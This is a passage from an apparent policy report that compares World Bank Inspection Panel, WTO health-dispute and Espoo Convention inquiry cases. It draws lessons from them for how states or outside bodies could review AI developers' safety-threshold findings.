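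In June 1999 the International Campaign for Tibet, a US-based organisation, complained on behalf of people in the area. Six days later the Board approved the wider project but withheld money for the Qinghai component until it had considered the results of any Panel review. Probe International (2000), a Canadian campaign group, notes that the components in Gansu and Inner Mongolia went ahead. The Panel has no power to order a freeze, so without the Board's decision the work in Qinghai could have started before the Panel finished its report.

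The Panel recommended an investigation, but it also faced the rule against foreign representatives. Only the Board could decide whether an American organisation could represent Tibetan herders, and deciding would have taken time. According to the World Bank Inspection Panel's *Board wants Panel to investigate whether the Bank has observed its policies* (1999), the directors avoided the delay by using their own power to order an investigation. People who are afraid to complain in their own name may need an institution to complain for them.

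The investigators found good reason for this fear. Some of them went out in the evenings without officials or changed their itinerary without notice, and people who had praised the project in public meetings sometimes opposed it in private. Management had relied on surveys that recorded respondents' names, and officials often filled in the forms themselves or were present when villagers did. Nobody had surveyed the 2,411 herders who crossed the site with their animals, although they made up 60 per cent of the people the project would displace against their will. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had insisted on confidential interviews when it worked in the same province, and it got them.

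Management defended category B partly by noting that the Bank had given it to many similar farming projects in China over the previous ten years. Some staff added that the policies left such decisions to management's judgement, and others said that things were done differently in China. The Panel accepted that the policies left some room for interpretation, but it found nothing in them to suggest that past practice or a country's political system could change what they required.

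This reflected a disagreement over what it means to comply with a rule. A minority of the staff, including some senior people, thought it was enough to carry out each required step. Most thought the work also had to meet professional standards of quality, and the Panel agreed. The difference mattered in this case because the Bank had completed an environmental assessment, but the assessment did not compare the project with any alternatives and left whole villages outside the study area. Under the minority's view, management could have cited the completed assessment as evidence that it had complied.

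In its April 2000 report, the Panel found that placing the project in category B did not comply with Bank policy. Several parts of the project, including the dam, the irrigation and the resettlement, were on the annex's list of typical category A projects. The policy also defined effects as "sensitive" if they involved vulnerable ethnic minorities or forced people to move, and the project did both. The Panel found breaches of other policies, including those on indigenous peoples and the disclosure of information, but found that the Bank had substantially complied with its rules on dam safety.

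The Panel compared a few undisputed facts with the wording of the policy and concluded that the Bank should have carried out the fuller assessment. It did not need to predict whether the project would ruin the herders or harm the environment, and only that assessment could have shown how bad the effects would be. A similar finding against an AI developer would require the developer to test the model more thoroughly or treat it as above the threshold, but would not show that the model was dangerous.

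In June, management proposed that China carry out detailed new environmental studies before any money was paid, and sources at the Bank said management also wanted independent experts to have access to the area, according to a news report archived by Global Policy Forum (2000). Several directors also wanted the Board to vote on the project again after the studies. China refused this condition. In July it withdrew its request for the $40 million and announced that it would use its own money. The Panel's work kept the Bank out of a project that broke its policies, but it did not protect the herders from the project, and they lost whatever safeguards the Bank might have attached to its loan.

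### The 2026 merger

The Panel covers only the Bank's lending to governments. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, has a separate complaints body called the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman. On 8 June 2026 the Board voted to merge the Panel, the Ombudsman and the mediation service into a single Independent Accountability Mechanism. The World Bank (2026) expects the merger to make complaining simpler.

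The task force had spent months studying the idea. Its draft report of March 2026 concluded that the existing bodies were working effectively overall. It discussed three possible structures, a single web portal for complaints, and ways to align the bodies' policies. The task force found the ombudsman easier to reach than the Panel and disagreed with the Panel's view of itself as a last resort. It recommended that civil society groups help choose the head of any new body, as they do at the ombudsman's office. The Bank published the final report only after the Board had voted.

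Critics worry about the new body's independence. Danny Bradlow, a law professor at the University of Pretoria, told the Bretton Woods Project that the unit investigating breaches can be independent only if the Board appoints it and management has no say over its work. Two legal academics who helped establish the Panel proposed in Global Issues keeping a three-member panel, partly because three people can resist pressure from management better than one. Stephanie Amoako of Accountability Counsel, which helps communities bring complaints, questioned in its *World Bank weighs consolidating its three accountability mechanisms* whether a merger would improve results when the existing bodies generally worked well.

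The Bank replied that the new body will be independent of management and report directly to the Board, and that its policy will follow "non-regression", meaning that complainants should not have weaker protection than before. But the Board voted before anyone had written that policy. Until the Bank adopts one, the Panel and the ombudsman continue under their existing rules, and pending cases are not affected. In July the Panel's chair, Ibrahim Pam, also became acting head of the ombudsman's office until the Bank appoints someone to lead the merged body (Dabang 2026, *Nigeria’s Ibrahim Pam Named Acting Head Of World Bank Accountability Office*).

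That June, the Board gave the critics another reason to worry. The ombudsman had found that the IFC broke its own sustainability rules when it invested in six Cambodian microfinance lenders, whose customers lost land and livelihoods. In TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026), Amoako and Megan Pearson, who campaign for people bringing such complaints, write that the Board set these findings aside after accepting the IFC's argument that its rules did not cover microfinance. The Board also stopped the ombudsman from taking up other complaints about microfinance, and the head of the office resigned. Microfinance experts disagree with the IFC's reading of the rules, but the institution under review had the final say on what they meant.

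### Testing an AI developer against its own policy

A panel of this kind could be useful when a state doubts that a developer followed its own procedure. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are roughly equivalent to the Bank's operational policies. A reviewer who could question the company's staff might learn who approved a result and whether anybody objected. In the Qinghai case, the consultant's advice to change the category was some of the most telling evidence, and outsiders would never have seen it without the Panel. Similarly, a system card need not mention that one of the company's biologists disagreed with the final judgement.

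The reviewer could sometimes look beyond procedure. If a developer's policy promises that its testers will make a serious effort to bring out everything a model can do, a weak effort breaks the policy even if the testers completed every item on their checklist. The Panel took this approach to the Bank's environmental assessment. The approach would not allow a reviewer to overrule a reasonable scientific judgement. Reviewing the judgement itself is closer to what a WTO panel does when a country restricts imports on health grounds.

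The reviewer's ability to show a breach would depend on how specifically the policy was worded. The Panel could decide the Qinghai case easily because the annex named dams and irrigation. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is worded far more loosely, so a reviewer would struggle to show that Anthropic had misapplied it. If Anthropic had listed specific results that would normally count as crossing the threshold, a state could complain that the model had achieved one of them.

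The Panel's requirement that complainants connect a breach to harm would need adjusting for AI findings. The rules already accept harm that is only likely, which suits a complaint about a weapon that nobody has built. But the villagers in Qinghai knew where the canal would go, whereas Kenya cannot show that an engineered pathogen would reach Nairobi rather than another city. A reviewer that required a direct threat to identifiable people would have to reject most complaints about AI models. A better test would be whether the complaining state could suffer serious harm if the finding were wrong.

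AI companies also have no equivalent of the Bank's Board. The Executive Directors represent governments, including those of the countries where projects take place, and they can withhold money from a project, as they did in Qinghai. A frontier developer answers to its directors and investors. If a panel reported to them, the decision would stay with people who have a stake in the release. If it reported to governments, it could not enforce anything unless those governments controlled something the company needed, such as access to their markets. Even the Bank had little influence over a borrower that could pay for the project itself.

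The hardest weakness to repair would be that the developer writes the rules. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development of more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on.

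If the company's safeguards had fallen short in January and it had carried on anyway, a panel would have found a breach. In March, with a rival close behind, the company could have done the same without breaking its policy, even though the danger to people in Kenya or Barbados would have been no smaller.

Anthropic may have been right about the competition, and a company should be able to correct a mistaken rule. But a developer can rewrite its policy without asking anybody outside the company. The Bank consulted governments and the public for about four years before its Board approved the present environmental and social rules in 2016, and the governments of borrowing countries were represented in the vote.

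A reviewer can prevent a developer from changing the rules mid-case by applying the version in force when the developer made its finding. The Panel did this with the Qinghai project, which it judged under the older of two environmental policies. The developer could still adopt a weaker policy in time for its next model.

California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days, but the law doesn't prevent it from weakening the framework.

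Unless somebody else sets a minimum standard, strict enforcement of voluntary promises could even encourage developers to make weaker ones. Critics have a clear basis for a complaint if a company commits to pausing at a particular test score and then doesn't, whereas it is almost impossible to show that a company broke a promise to use its best judgement.

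## Review of scientific justification in WTO food and health disputes

Unlike the World Bank's Inspection Panel, WTO panels review scientific judgements. When a government restricts imports of food, animals or plants on health grounds, another government can argue that the science doesn't justify the restriction, and a panel of three people, usually not scientists, decides. Since 1995 these rulings have probably become the most detailed treatment in international law of how an outsider should examine a scientific finding about danger, though the complaint is always that a government was too careful.

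### What a government must show

The WTO's rules on food and health measures are in the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, or SPS Agreement. "Sanitary" refers to human and animal health and "phytosanitary" to plant health. The negotiators wanted to stop governments from inventing health concerns to keep out foreign competitors.

Article 2.2 allows a government to apply a health measure only to the extent necessary to protect life or health. The government must base the measure on scientific principles and may not keep it without sufficient scientific evidence. Under Article 5.1 it must also base the measure on a risk assessment, its own or somebody else's. For a plant pest, assessors estimate how likely the pest is to enter the country, establish itself and spread, and how much damage it would do. They must consider the available evidence and practical matters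 such as how the exporting country grows and inspects the product.

When there is too little evidence for a risk assessment, Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement lets a government adopt a provisional measure based on the information it has, provided that it looks for the missing information and reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

Each state chooses its own appropriate level of protection, the degree of safety it wants, and a panel cannot order it to accept more risk. But under Article 5.6 the state may not restrict trade more than necessary to reach that level. A complainant wins on this point by identifying another measure that is reasonably available, reaches the same level and restricts trade significantly less. Before it complains, a government can ask another to explain a measure that hurts its exports, and Article 5.8 obliges the other to answer if the measure doesn't follow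 an international standard.

Until 2019 either side could appeal a panel's ruling on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing bench of seven.

### Hormones in beef

In the 1980s the European Communities (now the EU) banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, wherever the cattle came from. The United States and Canada, where farmers used these hormones, complained to the WTO in 1996. The case concerned six hormones. The Appellate Body's 1998 report, *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)*, settled several questions that any reviewer of a safety finding has to answer.

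The Appellate Body reversed the panel on the burden of proof, the rule on which side loses if the evidence doesn't settle the matter. The panel had put the burden on the EU because the EU had imposed the measure and had departed from international standards. The Appellate Body held that the burden moves to the government defending its measure only after the complaining government presents a prima facie case, one strong enough to win if the other side fails to answer it. Governments have a right to choose more safety than the international standard provides, and the judges thought that an extra burden of proof for doing so would often amount to a penalty.

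The EU also complained that the United States and Canada refused to submit the studies on one of the hormones, melengestrol acetate, because they were proprietary and confidential. Both countries had authorised the hormone based on their own assessments. The EU lost on that hormone along with the other five. A state that disputes an AI finding would face the same difficulty from the start, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence.

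The judges also had to settle the standard of review, or how closely a panel should examine the science. The EU described two extremes, in which a panel either decides the question afresh (de novo review) or defers to the government and checks only whether it followed the proper procedure. The Appellate Body rejected both because panels are poorly equipped to redo the science, and a panel that simply accepts the government's conclusions hasn't made the "objective assessment of the facts" that WTO rules require.

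The EU's final defence was the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a serious danger before the science is certain. The Appellate Body declined to say whether the principle had become a general rule of international law, and held that it did not override the duty to base a measure on a risk assessment. It added that panels should remember that responsible governments commonly "act from perspectives of prudence and precaution" when harm may be irreversible. In the same case, Norway argued that one state may tolerate almost no deaths from a substance while another accepts one per million people a year, and that the choice belongs entirely to each state.

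The EU lost because its studies were too general. They showed that the hormones could cause cancer, but they didn't examine the residues in meat from cattle given the hormones for growth. An objection to an AI finding could fail in the same way if it cited research on the dangers of language models in general but none on the model in question.

### The 2008 test and the choice of experts

The EU kept its ban and commissioned new studies. In 2003 it adopted a directive that permanently banned one hormone, oestradiol-17β, and provisionally banned the other five under Article 5.7. It then argued that the United States and Canada should drop the trade sanctions they had imposed in the meantime. They refused, and the EU filed its own complaint. The WTO Appellate Body decided the appeal in *United States – Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC – Hormones Dispute* (2008).

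The test from that ruling has four steps. The panel first identifies the scientific basis for the measure. It then checks whether this science comes from a respected and qualified source and meets the standards of the relevant field, although most scientists need not agree with it. Next, it checks whether the government's reasoning from the science is objective and coherent. Finally, it asks whether the risk assessment's result sufficiently warrants the measure. The WTO Appellate Body's *Australia – Measures Affecting the Importation of Apples from New Zealand* (2010) later restated that the panel doesn't determine whether the risk assessment is correct, only whether "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence" support it.

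The Appellate Body had reversed the first hormones panel's ruling on the burden of proof. It faulted the second panel for its choice of experts. Two of the scientists that panel consulted, and relied on heavily, had taken part in the work of JECFA, the international committee on food additives whose favourable evaluations of the hormones the EU was disputing. The Appellate Body found that this had compromised the panel's impartiality. It also found that the panel had erred by surveying its experts and siding with the majority, in effect conducting a new risk assessment. The Appellate Body reversed the panel's findings against the EU's bans but could not determine whether the bans were lawful.

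It would be hard to find reviewers of AI findings who have no conflicts of interest. Few people know how to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, and many of them work for developers or depend on developers for access. Excluding everyone with industry ties could leave no competent reviewers. The narrower rule that follows from the hormones case would exclude anyone who had worked on the disputed finding or on an earlier finding it relies on.

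The 2008 ruling also addressed when a government can again call the evidence insufficient after good risk assessments exist. The panel had required a "critical mass" of new information that overturns the fundamentals of what scientists knew. The Appellate Body considered this too rigid, since few discoveries amount to a paradigm shift. New evidence from a qualified and respected source is enough if it casts doubt on whether the older evidence still allows an objective assessment of the risk. The possibility of further research is not enough, because more research is always possible. An existing international assessment is evidence that the science was sufficient, but the government can rebut that evidence.

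This would be a workable rule for reopening a below-threshold finding. Researchers might publish a way of prompting a model that gets much better laboratory advice from it than the developer's testers did. That would not show that the model is above the threshold, but it would put in doubt whether the old tests still support the finding.

### New Zealand's apples

Fire blight is a bacterial disease that can kill apple and pear trees. It is present in New Zealand but not in Australia, which had kept out New Zealand's apples since the 1920s. New Zealand asked for access in January 1999. Australia published its risk assessment in November 2006 and agreed to accept the fruit, but on conditions that New Zealand considered unjustified.

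Australia's analysts traced the path an apple might take from a New Zealand orchard to an Australian rubbish heap. They estimated a probability for each of eight steps, combined the steps in ten ways and concluded that 3.9 per cent of the apples would arrive carrying the bacterium. Their most likely figure for imports was 150 million apples a year, of which about 5.9 million would carry it.

The analysts next estimated the chance that the bacterium would pass from one of those apples to a living tree. They rated it "negligible". On their scale, that meant the event would almost certainly not occur, with a probability between zero and one in a million. They didn't think they knew enough to say which value in that range was most likely, so they treated all of them as equally likely, which gives an average of 5 in 10 million.

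A probability of five in 10 million per apple, multiplied by 5.9 million apples, gives about three transfers a year, before allowing for how close the apples came to trees or whether an infection would take hold. The calculation therefore implied that an event described as almost certain not to occur would happen every few months.

The table shows how the result changed when New Zealand recalculated it with a range that stopped at one in 100 million and left everything else the same. The last three rows apply Australia's own scales to New Zealand's figures and keep Australia's "high" rating for the damage from an outbreak.

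| | Australia's range | A range 100 times narrower |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of transfer per infested apple | 0 to 1 in a million | 0 to 1 in 100 million |
| Average of the range | 5 in 10 million | 5 in a billion |
| Transfers a year, before later factors | about 3 | about 0.03 |
| Predicted outbreaks | one every 22 years | one every 2,220 years |
| Yearly likelihood on Australia's scale | very low | extremely low |
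| Overall risk | low | very low |
| Restrictions needed | yes | no |

Australia aimed to reduce risk to "very low", so the choice of range determined whether it could justify any restriction. One of the panel's experts suggested a triangular distribution, which gives some values more weight than others. Even a triangular distribution that peaked at zero would have lowered the average by only a third, so most of the overestimate came from the range's upper limit.

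The analysts had borrowed the scale from work on other products and, according to New Zealand, never explained why it suited a product traded by the hundred million. The same range would yield a very small risk for a shipment of 100 animals. The Appellate Body held that the numbers assigned to a word like "negligible" have to match its meaning, and that the mismatch was enough on its own to put Australia's measures in breach.

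Australia also relied on the judgement of its assessment team wherever the evidence was limited. It argued that such judgements need only fall within a range that scientists would consider legitimate. The Appellate Body disagreed. It allowed governments to use a minority view as their scientific basis, but it treated expert judgement as part of the reasoning built on that basis, which panels review more closely. The assessors had to record how they reached their estimates and connect those estimates to the available evidence. On several occasions they had used their own judgement even though data existed.

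Australia objected that the panel should have looked only at the final conclusion. But the assessment gave no reasons for its conclusion apart from the steps, so a panel that couldn't examine the steps would have had almost nothing to review. The panel also didn't have to show that each error was serious by itself. It had found four of the eight steps unsupported and rejected New Zealand's criticism of two others for lack of proof, and the faults together were enough.

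New Zealand did less well on its other main claim, that limiting imports to ripe, symptom-free apples would keep Australia safe enough. The panel had accepted this largely because Australia's assessment exaggerated the risk. The Appellate Body reversed the finding, because a bad assessment of a danger doesn't prove that the danger is small. The complainant has to show that its alternative would achieve the importing country's chosen level of protection, and the panel has to decide for itself whether it would. Australia reviewed the risk again and allowed the imports in 2011, twelve years after New Zealand had asked.

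### Fish from Fukushima

After the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima, South Korea banned fish from eight Japanese prefectures and required extra radiation tests on other Japanese food. Japan proposed a less restrictive measure, testing for caesium and rejecting anything above a fixed limit. In 2018 a panel ruled against Korea, finding that Japan's measure would keep consumers well under 1 millisievert of radiation a year, the figure in Korea's statement of its level of protection.

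Besides the figure, Korea's statement aimed to keep radioactivity in food at the levels found in the ordinary environment, and as low as reasonably achievable. The panel accepted that all three elements were part of Korea's level of protection, but in effect tested Japan's proposal against the figure alone. The Appellate Body reversed the panel on this point in April 2019, and Korea kept its restrictions.

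A state can set its level of protection partly in words, and a reviewer has to give those words weight. But in the apples case the Appellate Body noted that a government may not define its level so vaguely that nobody can apply the rules to it. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold has no number, which alone would not be a defect under WTO law, but its vague wording might be.

### Disagreement over how closely to look

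Legal scholars disagree about how much panels should defer to governments. In *Food Fears* (2004), Andrew Guzman argued that panels should leave the substance of health rules largely to governments, because a trade body is badly placed to second-guess them. Vern Walker's 1998 article on the hormones dispute, in the Cornell International Law Journal, argued for deference on what he called science policy, such as whether to assume that a substance that causes cancer in rats at high doses harms people at low ones. Data often can't settle such questions, and Walker thought governments should decide them.

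In *Risk Regulation, Endogenous Public Concerns, and the Hormones Dispute* (2004), Howard Chang defended the demand for evidence. He worried that rules responding to public fear without good evidence can make the fear worse.

Alan Sykes (2002) doubted that panels can find a stable middle position between demanding real evidence of a risk and not demanding it. A government that wants almost no risk has to act against dangers too small or uncertain for anyone to document. Demanding real evidence takes away its right to choose that level of risk, but without that demand protectionists can claim to be cautious too. The apples and hormones rulings suggest that judges can do a little better by being tolerant about the science while holding governments to strict reasoning. Sykes's dilemma would still apply to the unlikely but catastrophic risks that matter most for AI, where even careful reasoning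 may have almost no evidence behind it.

### Turning the test round

The SPS Agreement limits how strict a government may be but doesn't require it to be strict. An exporter can challenge protection as excessive, but nobody can use the agreement to challenge a finding of safety as too lax. An importing state that distrusts such a finding can keep the product out and wait for the exporter to sue. That is usually enough for apples, because the bacterium has to arrive with the fruit. An affected state in an AI dispute can't protect itself that way from a pandemic that starts abroad, so it needs to be able to challenge the finding.

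The closest the WTO has come to such a dispute was a complaint by the United States, Canada and Argentina about genetically modified crops. Six EU countries had banned crops that the EU's own scientific committees had assessed favourably, so they were in effect objecting to a below-threshold finding. In 2006 the panel ruled against all their bans. The committees' work showed that there was enough evidence for a risk assessment, so Article 5.7's allowance for provisional measures didn't apply, and the six countries had no risk assessment of their own that supported a ban. The favourable assessments thus made it harder for states that doubted them to act, even provisionally.

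A reviewing body that applied the 2008 test unchanged to a developer's finding would defer to the wrong side. In food law, a respected minority of scientists can justify extra caution. The same rule would let an AI company justify releasing a model because a respected minority thought it safe, even if most virologists disagreed. The reviewer would have to reverse this part of the test and ask whether the finding adequately answers respectable scientists who think the model may be dangerous. The objecting state could then rely on a minority view, as the EU was entitled to do with hormones.

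The burden of proof would also have to work differently. New Zealand could challenge Australia's assessment in detail because Australia had published it in three volumes. An affected state has a system card that leaves out the sensitive results, so it would nearly always lose if it had to prove its case before the developer disclosed anything. It would be fairer to ask the state for a specific reason to doubt the finding, based on public information, and then require the developer to produce its records. WTO law already addresses refusals. In a 1999 dispute over aircraft subsidies, the Appellate Body held that a panel may draw adverse conclusions when a government withholds information the panel has requested.

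The rule on undocumented judgement needs no reversal. Anthropic's uncertain judgement that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 would pass a review like the one in the apples dispute if the company's records showed how the experts' observations led to it. A conclusion without such records would fail even if it were correct.

Volume also matters, but it favours the objecting state. Australia overstated a risk by multiplying an inflated probability by a large number of apples, whereas a developer could understate one by calling a probability negligible without multiplying it by the number of uses. If one conversation in 100 million gave somebody decisive help towards a weapon, a model that held a billion conversations a month would give such help ten times a month. These figures are invented, and there are far fewer real attackers than apples, but a reviewer could insist that the developer state how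 often it expects people to use the model and what it means by "negligible".

When a WTO panel finds a food restriction unjustified, the government should lift or repair it, and trade resumes. But a ruling that a below-threshold finding lacks support would leave the danger undecided, as in the Qinghai case, and the developer would have to do more testing. Article 5.7 is a reasonable pattern for the separate decision about what happens in the meantime. A temporary restriction would come with a duty to collect the missing evidence and a date for review.

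The SPS Agreement's rule that each importing state chooses the level of protection for its own territory is harder to apply to AI models. If every affected state could insist on its own level, the most cautious would decide for everyone, and some would accept no risk at all. Leaving the choice to the developer would bring back the main weakness of a World Bank-style review. A reviewing body would need a minimum level that states had agreed on beforehand, and no such minimum exists.

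### If a state bans a model

The SPS Agreement doesn't cover AI models. It applies to measures against pests, against diseases carried by animals, plants or their products, and against additives, contaminants, toxins and disease-causing organisms in food, drink or animal feed. A virus designed with a chatbot's help would be a disease-causing organism, but the chatbot itself would fall outside the definition. The definition can't be read to cover cyberattacks either.

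Other WTO rules could still apply to a government that bans a model. If people there use the model over the internet, the ban probably restricts a service, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) applies. Under GATS, each government lists the sectors it has promised to open. The EU and many other members have made broad promises on computer services, though no panel has decided whether a chatbot counts as one. A government that made no such promise would have more freedom, but it would generally still have to treat American and Chinese models alike. Only governments can bring WTO complaints, so Anthropic couldn't bring one itself, but the United States could do so on its behalf.

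The government could defend the ban as necessary to protect human life or health. It would not need the formal risk assessment that Article 5.1 requires for food, but it would have to prove that the exception applies. In an SPS case, by contrast, the complainant must first make a prima facie case. The complainant would then propose a milder measure, such as blocking biology questions or requiring users to verify their identity.

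If the product is a physical good with a model inside, such as a robot, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade could apply. It forbids technical rules that restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security. Members disagree about which rules cover digital trade. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports that some members want the existing rules on goods, services and intellectual property to apply regardless of the technology. The members' 1998 promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions lapsed in March.

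The case law on health exceptions is fairly favorable to cautious governments. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that states have a duty under international law to regulate AI, cites a dispute over France's ban on asbestos. In that case, the Appellate Body accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a "divergent, but qualified and respected, opinion". Expert warnings about AI might meet that description. But the scientists in the asbestos case had decades of deaths to study. A government that banned Opus 5.5 would also have to explain why it trusted the critics over test results it had not seen.

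### What a winning government gets

The WTO asks a government that loses a dispute to bring its measure into line with WTO rules, but doesn't order it to pay damages for past harm. If the government doesn't comply, the winner may impose trade sanctions roughly equal in value to the trade it is losing.

In the hormones case the United States asked to impose trade sanctions worth $202 million a year, and in 1999 the arbitrators allowed $116.8 million. The United States then put 100 per cent duties on a list of European products that included Roquefort cheese, whose makers had no part in the dispute. The EU kept its ban for a decade under these sanctions, which an economy of its size could afford. In 2009 the two sides settled on a quota for hormone-free beef, and the United States wound down the duties.

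A small state has more trouble winning anything. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of about 100,000 people, complained in 2003 that the United States was shutting out its online betting companies. The Appellate Body agreed in 2005 that the United States had promised to open its market to such services and that a complete ban broke the promise. It accepted that the American laws could be necessary to protect public morals, but it rejected the defence because the United States had not shown that it treated foreign and domestic companies alike. Another American law appeared to let people in the United States bet on horse races remotely.

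The United States set about withdrawing the promise instead of changing its laws to comply. WTO rules permit this if a government negotiates compensation. Antigua asked the arbitrators for the right to impose sanctions worth $3.4 billion a year and got $21 million. Because tariffs on American goods would mostly have raised prices for Antiguans, the arbitrators let Antigua suspend protection for American copyrights, patents and trademarks. The WTO gave final approval in 2013, but Antigua is not known to have used the right.

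These sums measure lost exports, so they would make little sense as a remedy for an unsafe AI model. The objecting state wants the developer to retest or restrict the model, and an award of $21 million a year in unpaid royalties wouldn't make the developer do either.

Since 2019, a government that loses before a WTO panel has been able to appeal "into the void". The Appellate Body has no members, and the panel's ruling has no legal force while nobody can hear the appeal. Mail & Guardian counts 25 such appeals, four of them in the past year. The United States accuses the Appellate Body of exceeding its mandate and has blocked every new appointment. It did so for the 100th time on 25 September 2026, according to McLoone's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* (2026). The United States is also the most frequent complainant, with 124 cases.

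Governments still use the panels. They had brought 55 new cases since the paralysis began, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, says it is a myth that the system doesn't function. Some losing governments choose not to appeal. But reform talks have produced many ideas and little prospect of agreement, according to Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026).

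In 2020 a group of WTO members, including the EU, China and Brazil, set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), in which arbitrators hear appeals between participants and both sides accept the result. EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* reports that it has 61 members and has resolved two appeals. Barbados joined recently, so if the EU challenged a Barbadian ban on a European model, or Barbados challenged a European rule, the case could end in a binding ruling. The United States, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, has not joined. If it lost a case to Barbados, it could still block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal.

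## Disputes over whether cross-border harm is likely: inquiry commissions and the International Court of Justice

In a WTO complaint, one state argues that another is being too careful. Disputes about rivers and pollution, by contrast, usually arise because one state says its dam, canal or factory poses no serious risk across the border and a neighbouring state doesn't believe it. An affected state that doubts a below-threshold finding is in much the same position as that neighbour.

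The no-harm rule behind these disputes grew out of a 1941 arbitration, won by the United States, over a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes had damaged farms in Washington state. The arbitrators held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. Lawyers now apply a broader version to cross-border damage in general. It requires a state to exercise due diligence, meaning a proper effort to prevent significant harm, which includes controlling private companies on its territory. A state that has done so isn't answerable for every accident.

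### The Espoo Convention

In 1991, governments meeting at Espoo in Finland adopted a treaty on assessing projects that could damage a neighbouring country's environment. The *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017), published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), gives the current text. The United States and Canada are also members of UNECE. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

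The convention lists 22 kinds of activity, including oil refineries, nuclear power stations, large dams and waterways for big ships. If a listed project is likely to cause a significant adverse impact in another member country, the country planning it must notify the other as early as possible, and no later than it tells its own public. The neighbour can then take part in the environmental assessment, its people can comment, and the two governments consult. The final decision must take due account of the assessment, the comments and the consultations, but the neighbour cannot veto the project.

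The country planning the project decides whether a significant impact is likely, so it notifies nobody if it thinks the project is harmless. Under Article 3(7), a member that expects to suffer harm can demand enough information to discuss the question. If the two still disagree, either can send the question to an inquiry commission without the other's consent. The commission is a small expert body that settles one factual matter.

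Under Appendix IV, each government appoints one scientific or technical expert, and the two experts choose a president. The president cannot be a national, resident or employee of either country, and cannot have dealt with the matter before. If a government refuses to appoint an expert, the head of UNECE makes the appointment, and the commission can finish its work even if that government does not take part. Both governments must hand over all relevant documents, and everyone involved must protect information they receive in confidence. The commission decides by majority, and its opinion must rest on accepted scientific principles and include any dissent. It has two months to deliver the opinion and can extend that by up to two more. The governments normally split the cost.

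### Romania and the Bystroe Canal

Romania was the first country to use this procedure. It shares the Danube delta, a World Heritage site, with Ukraine and Moldova. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the channels on Ukraine's side silted up and large ships had to reach the Black Sea through Romania, according to *International Courts versus Compliance Mechanisms*. Ukraine planned to dredge the Bystroe branch to reopen its own route, so Romania could lose shipping traffic as well as wetlands.

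UNECE's *Report of the Meeting of the Parties to the Convention* (2008) gives the chronology. Ukraine sent Romania a note about the project in December 2002 but didn't start the convention's procedure because it had concluded that a significant cross-border impact was unlikely. A US diplomatic cable published by the news site Scoop records another argument, that the convention didn't apply because Ukraine was working on its own territory. Ukraine approved the first phase in April 2004 and started work in May. Romania complained that month to the Implementation Committee, which reviews whether members follow the convention, and in August asked for an inquiry commission. The Committee then had to set the complaint aside because its rules prevent it from considering a matter that is before an inquiry.

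The inquiry started slowly. According to the minutes of a 2005 meeting (UNECE, 2005), Ukraine had given no date for paying its share of the budget. Romania asked the commission to proceed with only Romanian funding, but the convention's secretariat doubted this was practical. The commission delivered its opinion on 10 July 2006, almost 23 months after Romania requested the inquiry. The members of the convention later clarified that the two-month limit runs only from the day all three experts are in place. They also let the convention's own fund advance up to $20,000 to get a commission started.

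The commission, including the expert appointed by Ukraine, unanimously found that the canal was likely to have a significant adverse impact across the border. According to the cable, the commission expected dredging to destroy flooded land where fish spawn and birds nest, stir up sediment that harms fish downstream, and cloud the Black Sea where ships dumped the spoil. Ship traffic and later dredging to keep the channel open could hinder recovery. The commission expected the second phase to be worse than the first in some respects.

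Romania sent Ukraine five notes asking to take part in the environmental assessment. Ukraine had suspended work in June 2005, but a dredger returned to the delta on 4 November 2006, according to *Work resumes on Bystroe Canal* (2006), a report from the ICPDR, the commission that protects the Danube. In October 2006 Ukrainian officials had given the second phase its environmental clearance, based on documents that denied any significant impact on Romania. Ukraine did not send a formal notification until April 2007, and it was incomplete. In May it celebrated the canal's official opening. Ukraine also replied to UNECE in 2007 that it was still studying the inquiry commission's opinion.

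Romania had by then complained to the Implementation Committee again. Ukraine told the Committee in June 2007 that it had not yet made its final decision on the second phase. It made that decision on 28 December, after seeing the Committee's draft findings. The Committee learned of it in February 2008, three weeks after completing its report. The convention provides for no sanctions, but in May the members declared Ukraine in breach and issued a formal caution, to take effect in October unless Ukraine stopped the works and withdrew its approval. Ukraine promised to withdraw the approval, but the caution took effect anyway and was still in force in 2021. Large-scale works began in 2010.

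The pressure eventually had some effect. After complaints under this convention and another on public access to environmental information, Ukraine passed a law on environmental assessment in 2016. In November 2022, during the Russian invasion, Romania and Ukraine signed an agreement on how to notify each other and share documents. The agreement also creates a joint assessment commission, according to Environment-People-Law, a Ukrainian legal organisation. Ukrinform's *Ukraine, Romania sign deal on implementation of Espoo Convention* quotes the Ukrainian side as saying that it took "18 long years". The Implementation Committee still had the canal on its agenda in 2023 (UNECE, 2023).

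### What the Committee made of a wrong finding

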